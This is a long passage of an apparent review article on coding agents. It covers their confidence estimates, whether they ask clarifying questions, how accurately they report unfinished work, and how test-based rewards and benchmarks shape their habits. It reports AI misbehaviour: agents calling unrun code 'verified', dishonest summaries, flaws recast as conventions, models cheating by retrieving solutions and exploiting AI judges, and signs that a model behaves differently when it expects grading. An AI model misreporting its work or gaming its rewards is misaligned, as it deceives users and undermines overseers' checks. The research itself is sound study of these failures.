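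Confidence fell during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at the three-quarter point, which is below its actual success rate. The researchers call this "cold feet". The drop was little help in identifying failed runs, because estimates fell by about as much in runs that succeeded.

A model's low confidence partway through a task can be reasonable and still predict little about the result. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can resolve its early uncertainty by looking something up or asking the user.

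In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents that answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. Halfway through a run, the agents' stated confidence had a discrimination score of about 0.60, partly because they often abandoned one line of search for another. At the final step, the score was 0.85.

That is much better than the reviewers of finished patches did. This may be because a search agent can check its answer against each clue in the question, while a reviewer that cannot run the code has to judge it by reading. The models and tasks also differed.

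### Asking the model to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewing model to search for bugs before giving an estimate. Average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points but were still at least 20 points too high.

One patch for the book catalogue Open Library was meant to add a new identifier to search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that later code would drop the identifier before it reached the user. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

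GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates of success by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so it became no better at telling good patches from bad ones. Because most patches fail, lowering the estimates for any reason improves calibration. A simple statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates would have improved its calibration much more.

The other two models did seem to find real problems. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude by 16 and 8, but chance could explain both differences. The bug search more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

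### Estimates from newer models

The newer evidence is mixed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rate their own work on ProgramBench, where they rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The agents scored themselves from 0 to 100 without being told what the score should measure, and the researchers compared each score with the percentage of hidden tests the agent had passed. The scores from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were on average 20 points too high and had little relation to how well the agents had done.

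GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work. On several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its work too low, often by more than ten points. It gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

Opus 5 may not be much better than Opus 4.8 at judging its own work. It passed 96.8% of the tests on average, compared with 65.1% for Opus 4.8 in an earlier version of the experiment. A model that always estimated its score at about 85% would look overconfident at Opus 4.8's pass rate and underconfident at Opus 5's. On one very hard task, rebuilding the programming language PHP, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated their scores at about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5% respectively.

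*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. All three models lowered their estimates for harder tasks, but not by enough.

GLM-5.2 was better at comparing attempts. The researchers gave it 32 attempts at each task by one of the small models and had it pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect judge. The small model reached 54.2% when it judged its own attempts. On one task, it rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded.

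An agent's report that it has finished is also a crude statement of confidence. In Multi-step SWE, agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete without mentioning a failing check or missing requirement. Of all the steps reported this way, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of steps overall.

The value of these reports varied widely between models. Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall but only 26% of those it reported complete without reservation. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 82%, so its reports carried almost no information.

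### Does the model have doubts it does not act on?

Karpathy complained that models don't manage their confusion, which leaves open whether they notice it. If a model has no internal signal that something is wrong, asking how sure it is will achieve little. If it has a signal that doesn't affect its behavior, a better prompt or different training might get the model to act on it.

Coding models' internal activity offers some evidence of hidden doubt. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple statistical models, called probes, on the numbers that three small coding models compute internally as they work. The probes predicted whether a run would succeed. The best probe for each model and type of task had a discrimination score between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for predictions based on the probabilities the models assigned to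 their own words.

The information is therefore present in some form, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. A probe might also pick up signs that a task is hard without detecting any mistake. The models were small and are now old, so the result may not hold for the leading agents.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried to separate doubt about a task from doubt about a particular attempt at it. He or she trained a small model to state its confidence at every step and rewarded it when its confidence matched the final outcome. The tasks were text-based games and online shopping, not programming. Discrimination, or how well the stated confidence separated successes from failures, rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

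Part of that improvement reflected how far the run had progressed and how much text the model had written, which further experiments controlled for. After training, the model could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task.

The coding results mostly fit this pattern. Models in Kaddour and colleagues' study estimated their chances of success at least as well from the task alone as with the finished patch. Cuadron and Gupta's models could hardly tell correct code from incorrect code, and usually could not find a mistake even after learning that there was one. GLM-5.2 is an exception because it successfully chose between attempts, but it had the full record of each run, including error messages, and the attempts came from a much weaker model.

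Models therefore seem to have some usable sense of which tasks are hard, but they often fail to act on it. An agent that fabricates evidence has apparently registered that it lacks real evidence, and Fable 5.1 saw the warnings about its 11 functions before it dismissed them. Models are much worse at noticing that they have just made a mistake. Nothing in the record suggests that GPT-5 had any doubt when it began building its website in the wrong folder. It could have found the error with a single command that prints the current folder's name, and an agent can run that command out of habit, however confident it is.

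## Do models ask when a request is unclear, and report accurately when work is unfinished?

People seldom give a coding agent a complete description of a task, and in tests agents succeed far more often when they can ask for the missing details. But they tend to stop asking while many details are still missing, and they ask many questions the user can't answer. Newer Claude models are much more honest than older ones when they summarise a session that visibly went wrong. In real work, though, agents still describe work as finished or verified without checking it.

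### What one question would have cost

In the study by Tang and colleagues, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and got a page of trending memes that loaded more as the user scrolled. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that scrolling made this unnecessary.

The agent could usefully have asked, "Do you want numbered pages, or should more memes load as people scroll?" The developer could have answered in seconds, and the agent could not have found the answer in the code because it was a matter of preference. In the shop that rejects accented names, the agent can find the answer in the code that prints the labels, so it should look there before asking.

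Suppose a wrong guess requires ten minutes of rework and the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong. Guessing then adds three minutes of rework on average, so asking a question that takes half a minute to answer saves time. If the chance is only 2%, guessing adds an average of 12 seconds, and asking takes longer than that. The comparison also has to include any delay before the developer replies, since the agent would wait an hour for an answer if the developer were at lunch.

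Gaps or ambiguities in the request caused about 15% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. The share was higher in editors (18%) than on the command line (11%).

### Which missing details matter

To test whether questions help, researchers remove some details from a complete task description. A second language model plays the user and can supply those details if the agent asks. The researchers then compare the agent's success with the incomplete description alone, with the incomplete description plus questions, and with the complete description.

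In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified in three ways, leaving out different kinds of information but keeping the reports realistic. An agent running Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, attempted 700 of the rewrites without asking any questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

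The researchers then estimated how much each kind of information had contributed, using Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among several factors. The method compares the predicted chance of success with and without one kind of information, across many combinations of the others, and averages the difference. The table shows each kind's share of the total, next to the questions that two models asked in a later experiment. CLARITI is a small model that the researchers trained to ask questions.

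| Kind of information | Example | Share of importance | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error | An error message | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to fix it | Which functions to change | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and settings | The version of Python | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce it | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
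| Expected behaviour | The correct result | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside references | A linked manual | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The ranking is only a rough guide because the margins of error overlap. It applies to bug reports, where an error message can lead the agent straight to the faulty file. For a new feature such as pagination, the expected behaviour probably matters most.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most, but the evidence is shaky because their paper gives two versions of the figures. In one, vague reports most often lack details of the error, which are also the most important, so the mismatch largely disappears. In the other, they most often lack a description of the expected behaviour.

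### Training a model to ask

Models also need to ask questions the user can answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually share an error message, but is unlikely to know the order in which a program's internal layers run. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions qualified. Real users could probably answer more, since they can run a command or take a screenshot.

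The researchers first trained CLARITI on 3,000 examples of missing details turned into questions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward questions that were answerable, specific to the report, aimed at important information and not already answered in the report. They tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports, and Seed OSS 36B did the coding in every case.

| Source of extra information | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
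|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| Questions from GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Questions from GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Questions from CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| The full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues stress that it reached 88% of the success rate achieved with full reports, but the agent reached more than half of that level without asking anything. CLARITI's questions recovered 75% of the success lost to missing details, compared with 69% for GPT-5's.

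One report described stray spaces in PDF documents. GPT-5 asked the user for a small sample project and an intermediate file, and asked what kind of spaces the file contained. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. On another report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. However, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. 34% of GPT-5 nano's questions were also answerable, and they still raised success by seven points, so something else probably contributed to the drop in success.

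### Asking before a large project

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on bigger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace where several of the researchers work. The agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then had to build the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67% of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

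Two cheaper models also attempted the tasks without asking anything, and again with the complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | Its own questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The gains are much larger than for bug reports, probably in part because the tests expect particular inputs and outputs that an agent can hardly guess. A large gap still remained because all nine models stopped asking too early, when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average. A real client might volunteer more than the simulated one, which answered only what the agent asked.

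The models did not always understand the answers they got. When Li and colleagues quizzed them on requirements that the client had fully explained, between 2.8% and 6.4% of their responses were wrong.

When the researchers also let the two cheaper models keep asking questions while writing the code, success fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their old assumptions with the client's new answers. The mid-task alternative to plan mode that Karpathy wanted may therefore reduce success, though stronger models may be better at revising what they have already built.

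### How often agents ask in ordinary use

In both studies, the researchers told the models to ask. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark that removes the goal or a necessary condition from a coding problem, gives agents a similar instruction. Such tests measure how well a model asks when told to, but Karpathy complained that models don't ask on their own.

The best evidence on whether models ask when a request is unclear comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic's chart shows that on the most complex tasks Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

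Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 35%, Claude offered a choice between approaches, which Karpathy said models failed to do. It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), request passwords or access (12%), and get approval (11%).

Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Users' interruptions suggest that it also failed to ask some necessary ones. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct something (32%), and Claude could presumably have asked for some of that context. However, Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting, and Anthropic's researchers could not check the sessions by hand because of privacy rules.

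The complaint continued with later models. In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, Mowshowitz collected users' reactions to a model released several months after Anthropic's study. One user said the model was "very eager to leap into action" when they were still discussing approaches with it, and considered using plan mode for the first time in months.

### The case against asking more

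Each question interrupts the user, and people often use agents so that they can do something else. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. If someone leaves an agent working overnight and it stops after five minutes to ask about the colour of a button, it does no more work until they return in the morning.

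Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve results. In experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the share of them that users could answer fell. Some developers in Tang and colleagues' sessions also complained that agents asked for needless confirmation.

An agent can also choose the option that is easiest to undo, carry on, and tell the user plainly what it assumed. The agent on the meme site mentioned scrolling before it started, but only in a list of planned changes, where the developer could easily miss it. A sentence such as "I'll load more memes on scroll instead of adding numbered pages" would have made the guess obvious without requiring anything from the developer.

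### When the user is wrong

Sometimes a request is clear but rests on a mistake. The shop's owner might tell the agent to fix the checkout page when the fault is in the code that checks names. An agent that accepts the owner's diagnosis could spend an hour on the wrong file, or add a workaround to the checkout page that hides the fault.

The company behind the code editor Cursor includes unclear or mistaken requests in its own benchmark, CursorBench. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an interview with the Cursor engineer Nate Schmidt, describes a task in which the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model challenges the user or follows the mistake into a dead end. In another task, the user pastes in an error report and writes only "fix".

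Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on the whole benchmark, a record at the time. The score was so high that Cursor's team suspected cheating and read the model's reasoning, but Schmidt reports that the model was finding solutions other models had missed. The score is weak evidence about whether the model pushes back, because the interview doesn't include a separate score for the task with the wrong module. Both companies also have an interest in a good result, since Anthropic sells the model and Cursor sells access to it.

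The two tasks also test investigation more than asking the user questions. An agent can discover by reading the code that the user has blamed the wrong module, and it has to work out what "fix" means without help. A model could therefore do well on both without ever asking a developer to clarify a request, such as whether they want numbered pages.

*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, summarises the system card, Anthropic's report on the two models' abilities and safety tests. In one test, a teammate gave the model a subtly wrong command. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, tended to run the command and repair the result, while the older Opus 4.8 tended to check the command first.

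Models can also push back too much. Several of the users Mowshowitz quoted found Opus 5 argumentative. Another thought its objections were more useful than Opus 4.8's but wished it would trust the user a bit more.

### Summaries of a session that went wrong

Users depend most on an agent's reports about its own work when they don't read the code. Anthropic tests these reports by giving a model the record of a coding session that left failing tests, missing features and unapproved design decisions. The model then writes a status update or pull request description, and Anthropic counts the model as dishonest if it misrepresents the state of the work.

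Digital Applied gives these rates from the system card:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

A related test also showed a large improvement. When models were asked about a command they could not look up, Opus 4.6 invented an answer 54% of the time, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 never did.

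A summary can disclose a flaw and still mislead. In another test, Mythos 5 noticed every flaw Anthropic had planted in some existing code, but was more likely than Opus 4.8 to present the flaws as deliberate design choices. In one case, the code silently replaced missing values with zeros. Opus 4.8 fixed this and explained how to reverse the fix, while Mythos 5 kept the behaviour as a "convention".

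Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false. That is a different test from the session summaries, so the two results don't conflict.

### Why false reports persist in real sessions

Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of complaints in Tang and colleagues' sessions, but this need not contradict Anthropic's results. Complaints of all kinds became rarer, so the share could rise even if complaints about false reports also became rarer. For example, if complaints fall from ten per hundred messages to five, and those about false reports fall from two to one and a half, their share rises from 20% to 30%. The sessions also predate Fable 5. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were current in the last months of the study, are the two models with high rates in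 Anthropic's test.

The test also covers only one kind of false report, in which the model does not honestly describe failures that are already in the record. In real work, the record may contain no failure because the agent never looked for one. One developer in Tang and colleagues' study asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that it worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

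Mythos 5 made the same kind of mistake when used inside Anthropic, despite its low rate of dishonest summaries. Digital Applied describes several cases that Anthropic picked from 886 everyday uses of a near-final version. In one, the model was monitoring a new software release and reported "no error movement at all so far". It had checked only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type piled up. In another, it rebuilt a process for handling revenue data and called the change "verified end-to-end", but it had never run the process, which failed as soon as the user tried it. Anthropic chose these cases to show the model's weaknesses, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

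Models can also report their work as worse than it is. Mowshowitz quotes a user who complained that Opus 5 had followed his instructions correctly and then told him it hadn't.

Models may also write more careful reports when they expect to be graded. Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity to look for signals that Mythos 5 expected a grader. According to Digital Applied, these signals appeared in about 24% of training sessions on the coding tasks where a model could most easily exploit the grader, but in only about 3% of real coding work. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the signals, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls or declared that it had followed the user's instructions, but its code stayed largely the same. The researchers did not repeat the test of session summaries with the signals suppressed, so nobody knows how much of the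 improvement depends on the model expecting a grader.

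## What part does training play, and do newer models make fewer of these errors?

Developers train coding models partly by rewarding code that passes tests, but code can pass even if it is needlessly long, repeats itself or relies on a guess the model didn't mention. Experiments show that changing the reward can change how models behave, but it is still mostly conjecture that rewarding passed tests causes these particular faults. Newer models score better when graders judge whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. They still make these errors, though the mix changes from one release to the next.

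### How reinforcement learning on code works

A language model first learns to continue text, including a lot of code that people wrote. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a training program makes its successful behaviour more likely. The measure of success is called the reward.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models turn real software projects into training tasks. The process works roughly like this:

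1. A program takes a pull request that fixed a reported problem and separates the fix from the tests that came with it.
2. It returns the project to its earlier state, and confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it.
3. The model reads a description of the problem and tries to solve it, usually several times.
4. The program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
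5. The training program adjusts the model so that the choices it made in passing attempts become more likely, and those in failed attempts less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix the shop that rejects accented names, and two pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25. A common training method subtracts that average from each reward, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failed attempt gets −0.25. The method applies that number to every step of the attempt, whether or not the step helped.

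### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

One of the two passing attempts might change three lines while the other adds 200, including a second copy of the name check, but both get +0.75. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent follows the owner's preferences or mentions its assumption that nobody needs the accents later.

This doesn't explain why models would write too much, because the short solution gets the same reward as the long one. Training may gradually favour extra precautions because they occasionally help an attempt pass and carry no penalty when they don't. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, the Italian edition of a guide for developers, reports a result that only partly fits this explanation. When Anthropic told the model to leave out unrequested additions and surplus test files, both fell substantially, with no measurable change in how often it completed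 the task. A reward for success alone would therefore do little to remove the extras, but it would also do little to encourage them if they don't help the model succeed.

Training on separate tasks might also contribute. In the Qwen Team's process, the model gets its reward after one change and never has to build on its own code. Goel and colleagues found that agents leave about as much unneeded code in a single patch as developers do, but Orlanski and colleagues found that programs deteriorate when agents extend them repeatedly. This explanation would fit both findings. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model on separate tasks and another on linked ones.

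The evidence that a reward can favour length is more direct when the grader is another language model. The Qwen Team used language models to judge web pages, and found that models could exploit judges that only read the source code by writing more code. A judge that opened the page in a browser and tried it out was harder to exploit. This finding is limited to AI judges of web pages, so it doesn't show that grading by tests also favours length.

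### Tests that reward the wrong behaviour

Tests can also reward wrong code or penalise correct code. The Qwen Team points out that a task description may leave out private discussions or old conventions that affect what a project's maintainers want. Some descriptions in its collection were only a few words long, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo. A model can pass such a test only by guessing what is required, so training on these tasks presumably encourages guessing.

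The team built an AI judge that explores each project and compares the instructions with the tests to find bad tasks. It assessed whether the tests matched the instructions less reliably than whether the instructions were clear. Training an internal Qwen model on the filtered tasks improved its results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

Models also learned to cheat, retrieving a copy of the solution in about 4% of the training runs that the team reviewed. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team then combined the task filter with a monitor that checked how the model reached its result. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved without cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

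This is good evidence that changing the reward can change a model's habits. But cheating is easier to detect than poor design. A monitor can check whether an agent downloaded the original fix, whereas the value of the extra labels in Kilo's small web shop depended on what the owner would add later.

The Qwen Team argues that a grader should be easy to run at scale, closely match what the user wants and be hard to exploit, and that existing graders usually meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check little of what the user wants. AI judges can check more, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Human experts are too slow to use at scale. The team therefore expects developers to keep rebuilding their graders as models improve.

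It also trained models on users' reactions, which raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. Unlike tests, this kind of reward can reflect that a model ignored a user's preference, but only if the user notices and reacts.

### Why guessing can pay

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to guess because most influential AI benchmarks give credit for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing is always better than admitting ignorance, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points on a one-point question.

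They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, a model should answer, because it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. Answering at 60% confidence would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should respond "I don't know" instead.

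Kalai and colleagues wrote mainly about factual questions, though they list SWE-bench among the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". The same argument may explain why coding agents don't ask questions, but this is an inference. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the developer who asked "could we paginate?" meant numbered pages. In a benchmark with no user to answer questions, an agent that builds numbered pages scores 0.7 points on average, while one that stops to ask scores zero. Mentioning the assumption in the final report doesn't change the score, because the tests check only the code.

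This argument can't explain every unchecked assumption. If the agent can find the answer by reading the code or running a command, checking makes it more likely to pass, so even a pass-or-fail reward should encourage checking. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that acting on a false premise was the most common cause of failed runs, and some of those agents could have discovered the error with a single command.

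Some users suspect that training causes these errors. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, complains in a customer story published by Anthropic that earlier models investigating software outages would "confidently claim the first plausible thing they discover and then stop". The article attributes this to training that taught the models always to give an answer, but it gives no experimental evidence.

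Experiments show that training can encourage the opposite habits. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI to ask more useful questions, and Hathidara trained a small model to state its confidence more accurately. These results don't show that training on tests had suppressed such habits. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Kalai and colleagues comes closer to showing this. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence was well matched to its accuracy before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the chart doesn't isolate the effect of training on code.

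### Rewarding individual steps

A single reward also doesn't show where a run went wrong. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came at step 7 of 27. A pass-or-fail reward would discourage all 27 steps, including the sensible ones before the error.

*FLARE* (September 2026) presents a method for training a small language model to judge each step an agent takes. For training examples from failed runs, a diagnostic program traces the failed tests back to the earliest step that led to them. In successful runs, the method spoils an important step, such as the plan, and has the agent continue from there several times. If the agent seldom recovers, the error counts as critical. The small model learns to reach similar verdicts using only the task and what has happened so far.

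During training, the coding agent gets a positive reward for safe steps and a negative one for risky steps. Later steps count for more, according to the formula

weight = (1 + log t) ÷ (1 + log T)

where t is the number of the step and T is the length of the run. With natural logarithms, an error at step 7 of 27 has about 69% of the weight of one at the last step, so early errors still matter.

These rewards improved results on four coding benchmarks by an average of 9.2% in relative terms, which would raise a success rate of 40% to about 44%. Using the verdicts to choose which runs a model should imitate produced a relative gain of 19.1%. The small model can also warn an agent while it works. One run with these warnings did better than five complete attempts without them and used a fifth as much text.

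These experimental results don't show that the method would make code simpler. The method penalises an error according to how much that type of error lowers the chance of solving the task. If duplicated code passes the tests and doesn't lower that chance, the method wouldn't penalise it.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Comparing models by the tests they pass has the same weakness as training on tests. Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode instead measures whether the people who maintain a project would merge a model's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the grading criteria. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so agents have to infer more of what the maintainers want.

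Some criteria are "blockers", which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change, such as wrong behaviour and edits outside the scope of the task. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest receive a score that also reflects qualities such as style and readability. One type of check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they test the fix.

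One task was to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of multi-line warnings and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output was correct, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, those warnings would be split between two places. The maintainer considered this serious enough to reject the code. Another maintainer might have accepted it, so the scores depend partly on individual standards.

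The table shows scores on the 50 hardest tasks in the original version.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, and the others come from Lu and colleagues. Developments Today's *Anthropic Releases Fifth-Generation AI Models* gives 5.7% for GPT-5.5, which does not change the ranking. Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8, but it belongs to a more powerful line of models, so the newer generation is not the only reason for the gain. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, as Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150.

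### The harder version of FrontierCode

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
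|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The eight models' scores are within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Models that seem similar on easier tasks may therefore differ considerably in how well they infer what users leave unsaid. Version 2.0 also has larger tasks, which could explain some of the wider spread.

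Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This can't be compared with Fable 5's 29.3%, because the tasks and criteria are different. Maintainers wouldn't necessarily reject the other 51% of Fable 5.2's changes, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. At least 49.1% of the attempts were acceptable, and possibly many more.

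The scores also depend on the scaffold a model runs in. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that Cognition uses different scaffolds, such as Claude Code and Codex. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, because Cognition keeps them private so that models can't train on them.

### What Anthropic says about its own models

Anthropic's developer guides describe habits that users may want to correct. The table summarises the main coding habits in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* and the guide to Fable 5.2.

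| Model | Habits that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Tidies or restructures code unasked at higher effort, writes comments that narrate the next line, makes unrequested backups |
| Fable 5.1 | Adds unrequested fixes and features, adds too many test files, rewrites whole files to make small changes |
| Fable 5.2 | Repeats existing code instead of merging it, reports nearby problems without fixing them, starts more helper agents than it needs |

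The guides focus on how each model differs from earlier ones, so a habit missing from a later guide may still exist. They also include no information on how often each habit occurs. But they suggest that the shift from meddling with nearby code to leaving it alone came with Fable 5.2.

All three guides describe a model that sometimes stops too early, for example by announcing its next step without taking it or by asking permission to do something the user has already requested. Anthropic calls this rare in Fable 5. In Fable 5.2, it happens more often at low and medium effort.

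Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5.1 that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, but warns that this may make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request. Training or instructing a model to finish more of its work may therefore lead it to make more unchecked assumptions.

Anthropic seems to trust its newer models more. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, it says it once gave Claude Code strict rules to prevent disasters such as deleted files, but has since removed many of those rules because its newer models can use their own judgement.

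### Fewer errors per decision or per task?

Whether newer models make fewer errors depends partly on how errors are counted. Tang and colleagues found that complaints per message fell, while Wang and colleagues found that newer models made more false claims but also solved more tasks. GPT-6 Astra's code is less repetitive than GPT-5.5's but more eroded.

Newer models also take on larger jobs, which leave more for them to decide. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 2026) explains that when the user hasn't specified something, Claude has to act on its best guess of what the user wants, and that it has to guess more often when there is more work to do.

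Suppose an older model makes ten guesses in a small task and each has a 95% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, all ten will be right about 60% of the time. A newer model might be right 98% of the time but make 50 guesses in a larger task. All 50 will be right only about 36% of the time. The newer model makes fewer than half as many errors per guess, but its user is more likely to receive work that contains at least one error.

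## Which instructions, tools and checks reduce these errors?

Some remedies clearly change how coding agents work, but few catch conceptual errors reliably. Agents write less tangled code when they get the program's structure in advance or see complexity measurements as they work. Standing instruction files barely change how many tasks agents solve. Tests that an agent writes after its code tend to repeat the code's mistakes. In one recent experiment, AI reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of plausible but wrong patches.

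### Instruction files

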